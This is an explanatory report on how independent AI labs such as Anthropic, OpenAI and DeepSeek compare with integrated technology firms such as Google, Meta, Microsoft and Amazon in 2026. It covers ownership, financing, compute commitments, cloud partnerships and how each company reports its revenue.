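# Frontier AI competition: independent labs and large integrated technology firms

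## Who builds frontier AI, and what makes a lab independent?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer questions, read documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. About ten organisations in the United States and China train such models or are trying to, and they fall into two groups. The first consists of companies whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The second includes Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group, which belong to large technology firms that made their money elsewhere, chiefly in advertising, before selling AI. Which group a developer belongs to may affect how fast it releases models and how carefully it tests them. But with so few companies to compare, any difference between the groups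 could also come from a particular chief executive, the year or a company's competitive position.

How close a model is to the frontier depends on the test. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. In the launch figures Amazon (2026) published, Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scored 21.3% and Fable 70.2%.

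### Training, inference and run rates

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds text and other data to a very large network of adjustable numbers, the parameters, while a program adjusts them so that the network predicts each next piece a little better. Exame (2026), in *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta*, reported that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and was still not a product in October. Pre-training yields a model that is good at prediction, and a second stage, post-training, shapes it into one that follows instructions.

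Data and staff are the other inputs. For an earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) drew on books, academic papers, news, multilingual text and specialist material, processed all of it in-house, and tried to remove text written by other AI systems. Staff numbers are harder to compare between companies. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database on AI companies, counts only the main AI division at a firm like Google. OpenAI's total includes many support workers whose counterparts at Google may work outside that division.

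In November 2025, Axios reported in *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* that training one frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that the cost would soon approach $1 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That sum covers experiments and customers' use of the models as well as finished training runs.

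Inference means running a trained model to answer users. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, whereas the cost of inference grows with every request. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo and $3 per million output tokens, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. A token is a word or part of one. At these prices, a customer who sends in a 10,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays 1.3 cents. Long jobs cost far more. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task on Amazon's internal software-engineering test. Many developers limit the cost by designing models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion, and MAI-Base-2 uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion.

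Public figures for AI companies' income usually give annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as the latest month times twelve or the latest quarter times four. In spring 2026 OpenAI was taking in nearly $2 billion a month, or roughly $24 billion a year, close to the $25 billion in annualized revenue that Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* attributed to it. Run rate measures the current pace of revenue and can be much higher than the amount a company has earned. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in seven months of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). If the rise had been linear, Anthropic would have earned about $1.75 billion in those seven months. Some reports instead give annual recurring revenue, which excludes one-off sales; Epoch AI expects the two to be similar for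 most AI companies.

### Four tests of independence

An independent lab is a company whose main business is developing and selling AI models, even if technology firms own part of it or it is publicly traded. An integrated firm is a large technology company that develops frontier models alongside established businesses such as search, advertising, cloud computing or devices. How independent a lab is in practice depends on where its capital comes from, who appoints its leadership, and who owns the computing capacity and distribution channels it uses.

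A company that sells little besides AI has no other profits to fall back on when a model disappoints, while Google can cover the losses from a failed release with advertising revenue. A lab also has to persuade investors at every funding round, whereas the head of an AI division has to persuade one head office. That head office can usually replace the division's head, but even a very large minority investor may be unable to replace the head of a lab. Infrastructure also matters because many developers rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and the largest of these now sell their own models.

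Google is at one end of the scale. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three largest clouds, trains the Gemini models and reaches users through Search and its office software. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* describes it as the only company native to all these layers. The other end would be a lab that earned all its revenue from its models, raised money only from investors with no other interest in AI, chose its own leaders and ran its own data centres. No company in the table fits that description.

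| Developer | Founded or bought | Owner | Main income | Top model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015, as a nonprofit | Microsoft (about 27%), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), other investors and staff | ChatGPT subscriptions, model access | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public shareholders since November 2026; earlier investors include Amazon and Google | Claude subscriptions, model access | Claude Fable 5.2 |
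| Google DeepMind | DeepMind 2010; Google bought it in 2014 | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Advertising (Alphabet as a whole) | Gemini 4 |
| Meta | 2004; present AI group 2025 | Public shareholders | Advertising | Muse Wonder series |
| SpaceX (xAI) | xAI 2023; SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | Public shareholders since June 2026; Elon Musk holds about 42% | AI and rented computing, satellite internet | Grok series |
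| Microsoft | 1975 | Public shareholders | Software, cloud | MAI-Thinking-1 (reasoning), MAI Code 2 (coding) |
| Amazon | 1994 | Public shareholders | Retail, cloud | Ergo |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, its founder (67.4%), other investors | Model access | V4.1 Flash |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Founders and investors, among them Alibaba | Kimi subscriptions, model access | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Public shareholders | Online retail, cloud | Qwen series |

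A developer's newest model is not always its strongest. Meta's latest, Muse Ember, came out on 9 November 2026, but *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta AI Research, 2026) presents it as a cheap model for routine work. Meta says its most capable models are the two it announced on 12 October (Meta AI Research, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). DeepSeek's top model, V4.1 Flash, is the smallest of a new family. DeepSeek (2026) reported that it beat the older flagship, V4 Pro, and from 14 September the company sent all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro is ready. Microsoft is in the table partly because of what it plans to build. The models it announced in November specialise in coding, security, images and speech, and it is still developing a general-purpose frontier model, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible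 licensing*.

### Companies near the line

DeepMind was an independent lab until Google bought it in January 2014, for about £400 million according to press reports. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in London in 2010 as a research company with private backers. After the sale, Google supplied its money, its computers and the products through which most people would encounter its work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its in-house AI team, Google Brain. The combined Google DeepMind is part of an integrated firm on all four tests. DeepMind also kept its name, its London base and Hassabis as its head, so a practice that distinguishes it from other developers may predate Google's ownership.

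xAI went the same way twelve years later. Musk founded the company in 2023, and on 2 February 2026 his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, announced that it was buying it with shares. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?*. In July the AI business took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. The merger probably changed little about who appoints the leadership, since Musk ran both companies beforehand and holds about 82% of the votes in SpaceX.

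SpaceX is the hardest company in the table to classify by income. Its AI segment brought in $7.56 billion, or 52%, of the group's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. Satellite internet brought in $5.2 billion. But the AI segment includes rented computing capacity. Anthropic, a competitor, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus supercomputer, TechTalks reported. If Anthropic paid that rate for the whole quarter, its rent made up about half of the segment's revenue. In that case, selling AI models is not SpaceX's main business, and SpaceX belongs with the integrated firms. The proportions may shift again, since committees of independent directors at SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, are examining a merger.

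Anthropic remains an independent lab after its stock-market listing because its income still comes from Claude. Before the listing, the company, which former OpenAI executives founded, took large sums from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which release their own models. It can now raise money from anyone who buys shares, but it still relies on others for computing capacity, as the Colossus rent shows. OpenAI may also go public. It submitted a confidential draft registration to the US securities regulator in 2026, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*.

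OpenAI's leadership is more independent of big technology firms than its infrastructure is. Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation does, but only the Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard (2026) explained in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*. In a document for investors, OpenAI named Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and warned that its business could suffer if the partnership ended, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. A spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure that had been in place for years, which makes the warning less alarming but does not reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

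The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until mid-2026. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of its AI research unit. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, in a round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang himself put in about 20 billion. He gave up very little control. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, with no votes and no access to the money for five years, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. By November, a further round of roughly 100 billion yuan had cut Liang's stake from 81.65% to 67.4%, and the company was preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*.

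DeepSeek is an independent lab by line of business, and its founder has told investors that fundamental research comes before short-term profit. He can take that position for now, since Chinese developers generally have less income to protect. By Epoch AI's count, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

Microsoft and Amazon are clearly integrated firms, but their investments blur the independence of the labs. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI and holds a licence to its models and products until 2032. It also named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026, *Microsoft 2.5*) that self-sufficiency in AI is a long-term mission. Microsoft already uses its own models for some of the work in Excel, Outlook and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

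In October Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now heads Microsoft AI, told employees that the company had used a quarter of the compute to train a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft based the comparison on technical information it had about OpenAI's models, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The result comes from Microsoft's internal tests and may not hold up outside them. Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a competitor, and few shareholders in that position know as much about the other company's engineering.

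Amazon has invested in Anthropic and committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and it rents computing capacity to AI developers. It also develops its own model, Ergo, which is not yet a substitute for the labs' best models. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, against 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amazon describes Ergo as a first step and plans to train larger models. Alibaba is in a similar position in China. It develops Qwen and has invested in Moonshot, whose Kimi models compete with Qwen.

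## How does each kind of developer pay for its models and reach customers?

An integrated firm pays for AI with money from its other products. Google, for example, sells advertising beside search results, spends part of the profit on data centres and chips of its own design, trains Gemini on them, and places Gemini in Search and in its office software. An independent lab raises money from investors, rents compute with it, trains a model, and then has to persuade people to pay for that model. Customers' payments cover the cost of serving them and, if sales go well, part of the next training run, while investors fund the rest.

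Integrated firms combine two old business practices. They use profits from one product to cover the losses of another (cross-subsidy), and they supply a product together with one the customer already uses (bundling). For example, a company whose staff already write in Google's office software can start using Gemini without choosing a supplier or signing a new contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have to win that company's business on the quality of their models.

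### Older profits and outside capital

A year ago Alphabet could pay for its data centres with the cash its businesses produced and still buy back shares. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reported that operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. That spending also exceeded the $39.2 billion operating profit of the segment that contains Search and YouTube. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no shares.

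The gap between capital spending and operating cash flow was wider than usual that quarter because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of chips for sale, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* explained. Over the first nine months of 2026, capital spending of about $132 billion exceeded operating cash flow by less than $5 billion. But Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the full year, which leaves at least $63 billion for the last three months.

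Meta is in a similar position, with operating cash flow of $32.8 billion and capital spending of $34.9 billion in the third quarter (Meta, 2026). It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It also created a class of non-voting shares, which, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Meta (Q3 Results)*, would let it raise money without weakening founder Mark Zuckerberg's control. The other big cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, are under similar financial pressure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted that by May 2026 capital spending was consuming most of the operating profits of the firms leading the build-out.

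Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to figures the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took from its share prospectus. It had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money. In November it went public to raise more. The base offering came to about $81 billion, including shares sold by existing holders, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company had also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

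OpenAI has also relied on large partners, chiefly Microsoft and Amazon. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimated to be three times what it spent in 2025.

The table gives figures for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Spending on infrastructure | Cash and securities |
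|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 40.6 | 51.4 (capital spending) | 265.1 |
| Meta | 64.6 | 13.0, after a legal charge of 9.9 | 34.9 (capital spending) | 82.5 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | about 9.8 (compute and infrastructure expense) | 131.7 (at 30 June) |

The spending column needs careful reading because owners and renters record compute differently. A firm that buys a server spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Alphabet's depreciation charge for the quarter was $8.4 billion, less than a sixth of what it spent on new equipment and buildings. It could therefore report rising operating profit in a quarter when it was short of cash. A lab that rents capacity usually records the cost as the capacity arrives.

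Both kinds of developer now raise money from investors, but on different terms. Alphabet can sell unsecured notes because lenders expect Search's profits to cover repayment. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its junior debt was yielding around 8.5%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Some of its supplier financing costs more than that.

### What a compute commitment obliges a lab to pay

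A compute commitment is a long-term contract to buy computing capacity, which the buyer must often pay for even if it goes unused. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by April 2036. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic has to make up any shortfall, so if it needed only $80 billion of computing, it would still owe Amazon the other $30 billion. It can leave the contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach.

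Other contracts are much less binding. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Adding SpaceX's $120.5 billion to Amazon's $110 billion combines a maximum with a minimum.

Labs sign such contracts because suppliers need time to build. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds it, the company has to buy short-term compute at a higher price. That happened in the third quarter of 2026, when an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change mainly to extra short-term compute and non-cash accounting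 charges. Ordering too much could be far worse. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company would go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and grew only fivefold.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion in six weeks, partly because of new or larger deals and partly because the totals counted different things.

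| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners named in a confidential prospectus |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | Outside sums of every deal named in the public prospectus, including estimates and maximums |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

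The lowest figure comes from *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The deals in the report add up to that figure: $161.2 billion for leases of equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom, $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $84.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and about $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up 80% of the total, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

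The $807 billion figure is MarketWatch's estimate, not Anthropic's, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* pointed out. Tom's Hardware reached the same upper figure by adding up the deals in the public prospectus. About $53 billion of the increase over $518 billion came from larger contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Another $86 billion came from contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, which the September figure left out. The largest part, up to $150 billion, was Anthropic's own estimate of what it might pay between 2028 and 2031 for more of Google's AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs).

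Anthropic's total of $900.9 billion excludes such open-ended agreements, which the company estimated at a further $150 billion to $175 billion. It covers contracts with stated amounts, including leases on facilities that have not yet opened. Without open-ended agreements, the October sum would be about $657 billion. The difference of about $244 billion must come from contracts that the October prospectus did not describe or that Anthropic signed afterwards. Radar Digital reported that when the total stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or came with a right to terminate.

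The timing of Anthropic's computing payments matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, roughly what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Its projected payments up to the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or 1.7 times the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can meet the first year's payments from cash it already has, but it needs a much larger business or new investors to meet the later ones.

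An integrated firm can meet similar commitments more easily. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion in purchase commitments and $130.5 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to its quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These sums equal about two years of Alphabet's revenue and include items such as video rights as well as chips and electricity. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, though that ratio will fall quickly if its sales keep growing.

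OpenAI has commitments of roughly $750 billion. Its registration statement was still confidential when Anthropic's became public, so outsiders cannot tell how much is due each year or how much is a required minimum rather than an option. The total is easy to confuse with the identical figure that the Wall Street Journal reported for Anthropic in October, which included deals still under negotiation, according to EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026).

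### Following a dollar through the cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. They also rent it computing capacity, sell Claude to their cloud customers, and develop or sell competing models. Published figures for Amazon's investment range from $13 billion to about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more to come in instalments as Anthropic's computing capacity grows. Hindustan Times reported that Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. These stakes bring little formal power. Amazon, for example, cannot own more than 12% of Anthropic and has no votes or board representative.

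Suppose Amazon pays Anthropic one dollar for a note that will convert into shares. Amazon's profit does not change, because it has swapped cash for an asset. Anthropic then spends the dollar on AWS, and Amazon books a dollar of cloud revenue. Amazon has its dollar back, less the cost of running the machines, and it still owns the note. If investors later value Anthropic more highly, Amazon can also record a gain on its stake. That gain was $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing.

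Anthropic uses the computing capacity to answer requests from paying customers, and in the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute. When a business buys Claude through its AWS account, Amazon bills the business, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, which Anthropic can spend on more computing. Critics call such arrangements "circular deals" because the investor's money returns to it as revenue. But customers' payments add new money, and they now exceed the money Amazon invests.

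Amazon's and Google's own investments in Anthropic can fund at most about a third of what it must spend on their cloud services. Even if Amazon invests everything it has promised, its total of about $33 billion will equal 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend on AWS. Google's $43 billion equals about 35% of its $121.3 billion minimum. Customers or unconnected investors will have to supply the rest.

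Broadcom's financing comes closer to the critics' description. Anthropic may borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, by issuing convertible notes, to cover lease payments on equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune. The notes cost 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Broadcom also partly guarantees a $63 billion deal in which banks finance a new company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price. Its liability could reach about $43 billion. Such guarantees make each loan safer for the lender, but a fall in demand for AI would hurt both the lab and its guarantor.

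In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, published a report on an earlier generation of these deals. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The contracts required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff said the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, make it costly for labs to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In March 2025, the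 UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

The staff's worry about exclusivity looks less serious for Anthropic now, since it rents from at least half a dozen suppliers and sells through the three largest clouds. But minimum payments that run into the 2030s make leaving expensive. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

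### Does integration win in the end?

The argument for the integrated firms is that they can outlast everyone else. They borrow on better terms, they can avoid paying a chip supplier's margin, and they already have billions of users. If frontier models become hard to tell apart, customers may take whichever one comes with the software they use.

The evidence supports the view that large integrated firms have an advantage in capital. Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and securities after a quarter in which it overspent. When Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. But the labs have not yet run short of money. Anthropic held more in June than Meta did in September. The advantage will matter most if investors lose interest in AI, because Alphabet would still have income from Search,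 while a lab with fixed payments into the 2030s would have to cover them with customer revenue alone.

Google's advantage in chips is weakened because it also sells them to competitors. TPUs are the largest item among Anthropic's named commitments, and Rijo reported that sales of complete TPU systems contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth. At the end of 2025 Google had about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, the equivalent of roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips, but about half of its machine learning capacity went to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million H100 equivalents and thought it unclear whether Google DeepMind had more. These rough estimates suggest that an AI division within a larger company has to compete for chips with the parent's paying customers and with the systems that choose adverts and posts.

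Even Google does not have enough computing capacity of its own. S&P Global (2026) noted that Alphabet expected lower margins in the third quarter because it was renting extra capacity from other clouds at higher cost. A lab that depends on competitors for capacity can face a worse problem than high prices if they refuse to supply enough. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

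Anthropic spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using its own software to assign jobs to each. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a plan the lab is developing called Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners would provide the buildings and power and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity itself. The lab is therefore taking on some of the work of an integrated firm, though the arrangement involves more partners and more debt.

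Integrated firms have had mixed results so far in using their existing products to reach AI customers. The Gemini app has reached one billion users, which a newcomer without Google's other products could not easily have done. Meta's apps reach 3.64 billion people each day, but its new AI product, Muse, had 2.5 million daily users after about six weeks, less than a thousandth of that number. Hargreaves Lansdown still called this a strong start, because people used Muse more, and stayed longer, than they had with Meta's social network Threads at the same point after launch. Muse's slow start may be due more to Meta's late entry into frontier models than to its structure as an integrated firm.

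Businesses that build software on AI models have mostly chosen the independent labs. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Observer, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on direct access to language models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86%. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic and based its estimates partly on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The survey also leaves out models that reach people inside a search engine or an office suite, where Google should do best. Even so, a lead that large suggests that bundling does not decide most purchases.

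Axios credited Anthropic's position largely to its early focus on business customers. Selling through several clouds also helped. Hindustan Times reported that the share of Anthropic's revenue coming through the cloud companies' marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. A business that already uses any of the three largest clouds can buy Claude on its existing account, which gives Anthropic some of the convenience of a bundle without having its own, but Anthropic pays its partners fees. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after those fees and marketing.

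For now, the labs are ahead where customers choose a model on its merits, but the integrated firms are in a stronger position if money becomes scarce. An integrated firm can also profit from AI without having the best model. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion. If Anthropic keeps taking customers from Gemini, Google will still earn money by renting computers to Anthropic, and it will still own part of Anthropic.

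## How fast is revenue growing, and can the figures be compared?

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, Mint reported. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, revenue rose 1,089% in 2025 to $4.59 billion, which implies about $386 million in 2024. Revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and slightly more than that in the third quarter alone.

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, which Epoch AI calculated as 3.2-fold growth per year in *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025). OpenAI had a head start on Anthropic, and over 2025 as a whole it still earned nearly three times as much, as PYMNTS noted.

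The table shows how the order changed in 2026. Revenue is in billions of dollars, and growth is over the previous quarter. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus. OpenAI's come from press reports of its investor documents and calls, so they are less certain.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Growth | OpenAI revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | 132% | 5.7 | – |
| Second | 11.56 | 144% | 6.7 | 18% |
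| Third | 16.96 | 47% | about 10 | nearly 50% |

In the third quarter, OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic for the first time in the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reported that OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier. Its annualized revenue then stopped growing and was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, mainly because of a weak response to its newest model, Hindustan Times reported. Sacra, a firm that researches private businesses, estimated in its company profile *Anthropic* that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to about $80 billion at the end of October.

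### Turning a quarterly rate into a yearly one

Quarterly growth compounds, so the yearly multiple is one plus the growth rate, raised to the fourth power. Anthropic's preliminary growth figure for the third quarter was 45%, and a company that kept growing at that rate would be about 4.4 times as large after a year (1.45⁴). OpenAI's 18% in the second quarter works out to about 1.9 times a year.

Converting quarterly growth to a yearly multiple magnifies small differences. Anthropic's final growth figure was 47%, not 45%, which raises its yearly multiple from 4.4 to 4.6. High quarterly rates can also give implausible results. At its second-quarter rate of 144%, Anthropic would have grown 36-fold in a year and reached about $410 billion in quarterly revenue by mid-2027, more than three times Alphabet's current quarterly revenue. Its growth rate fell by two-thirds in the next quarter. OpenAI's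 growth also varied widely. Its yearly multiple was 1.9 in the second quarter and about 5 in the third, and its revenue did not grow in October and November.

A quarterly total also does not show how revenue changed during the quarter. OpenAI's $10 billion in the third quarter equals an average pace of $40 billion a year, but by the end of September the pace was close to $50 billion. If that pace holds through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion. OpenAI could then report 25% growth over the third quarter, even though its pace had not risen since the end of September.

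The distortion was probably in the same direction for Anthropic a quarter earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gave the July figure, at which Anthropic would have earned about $5.5 billion that month. That leaves $11.4 billion for August and September together, an annual rate of roughly $68 billion. Most of the 47% increase over the second quarter had therefore happened by the end of July, and sales grew slowly for the rest of the summer.

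### A $100 sale through a cloud company

OpenAI and Anthropic annualize their revenue in similar ways. Both multiply revenue from the latest four weeks by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. An unusual month can therefore distort the result. For example, a customer who spends $1 million in four weeks on a one-off project adds $13 million to annualized revenue.

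The labs differ more in how they count sales through cloud companies. If a business buys $100 worth of Claude through its cloud account, the cloud company collects the $100, keeps a fee of, say, $16 and passes $84 to Anthropic. Anthropic reports the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a marketing cost, which accountants call gross reporting. Under net reporting, it would report $84 of revenue.

If the business spends the same $100 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, OpenAI's revenue rises by $20, because it receives 20% of such sales and reports only that share. The same purchase adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue, five times as much. Only $16 of the $80 difference comes from accounting. The other $64 comes from the contracts, under which Anthropic receives $84 and OpenAI $20.

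US accounting rules allow both methods. A company reports gross revenue if it is the "principal", meaning it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, and net revenue if it is an agent for someone else. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) explained that Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for Azure sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

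Reporting revenue net of payments to Amazon and Google would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 total by about 7.6%. Its sales through the two companies came to $2.16 billion that year, and it paid them about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar, by Reuters' calculation. The reduction is within the range of 6% to 10% that a person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios in September 2026.

The public prospectus points to a larger correction for 2026. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That increase alone equals 17% of the half-year's revenue. If Anthropic had subtracted all of it from revenue, it would have reported about $13.6 billion for the half instead of $16.3 billion. OpenAI reported $12.4 billion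 over the same six months.

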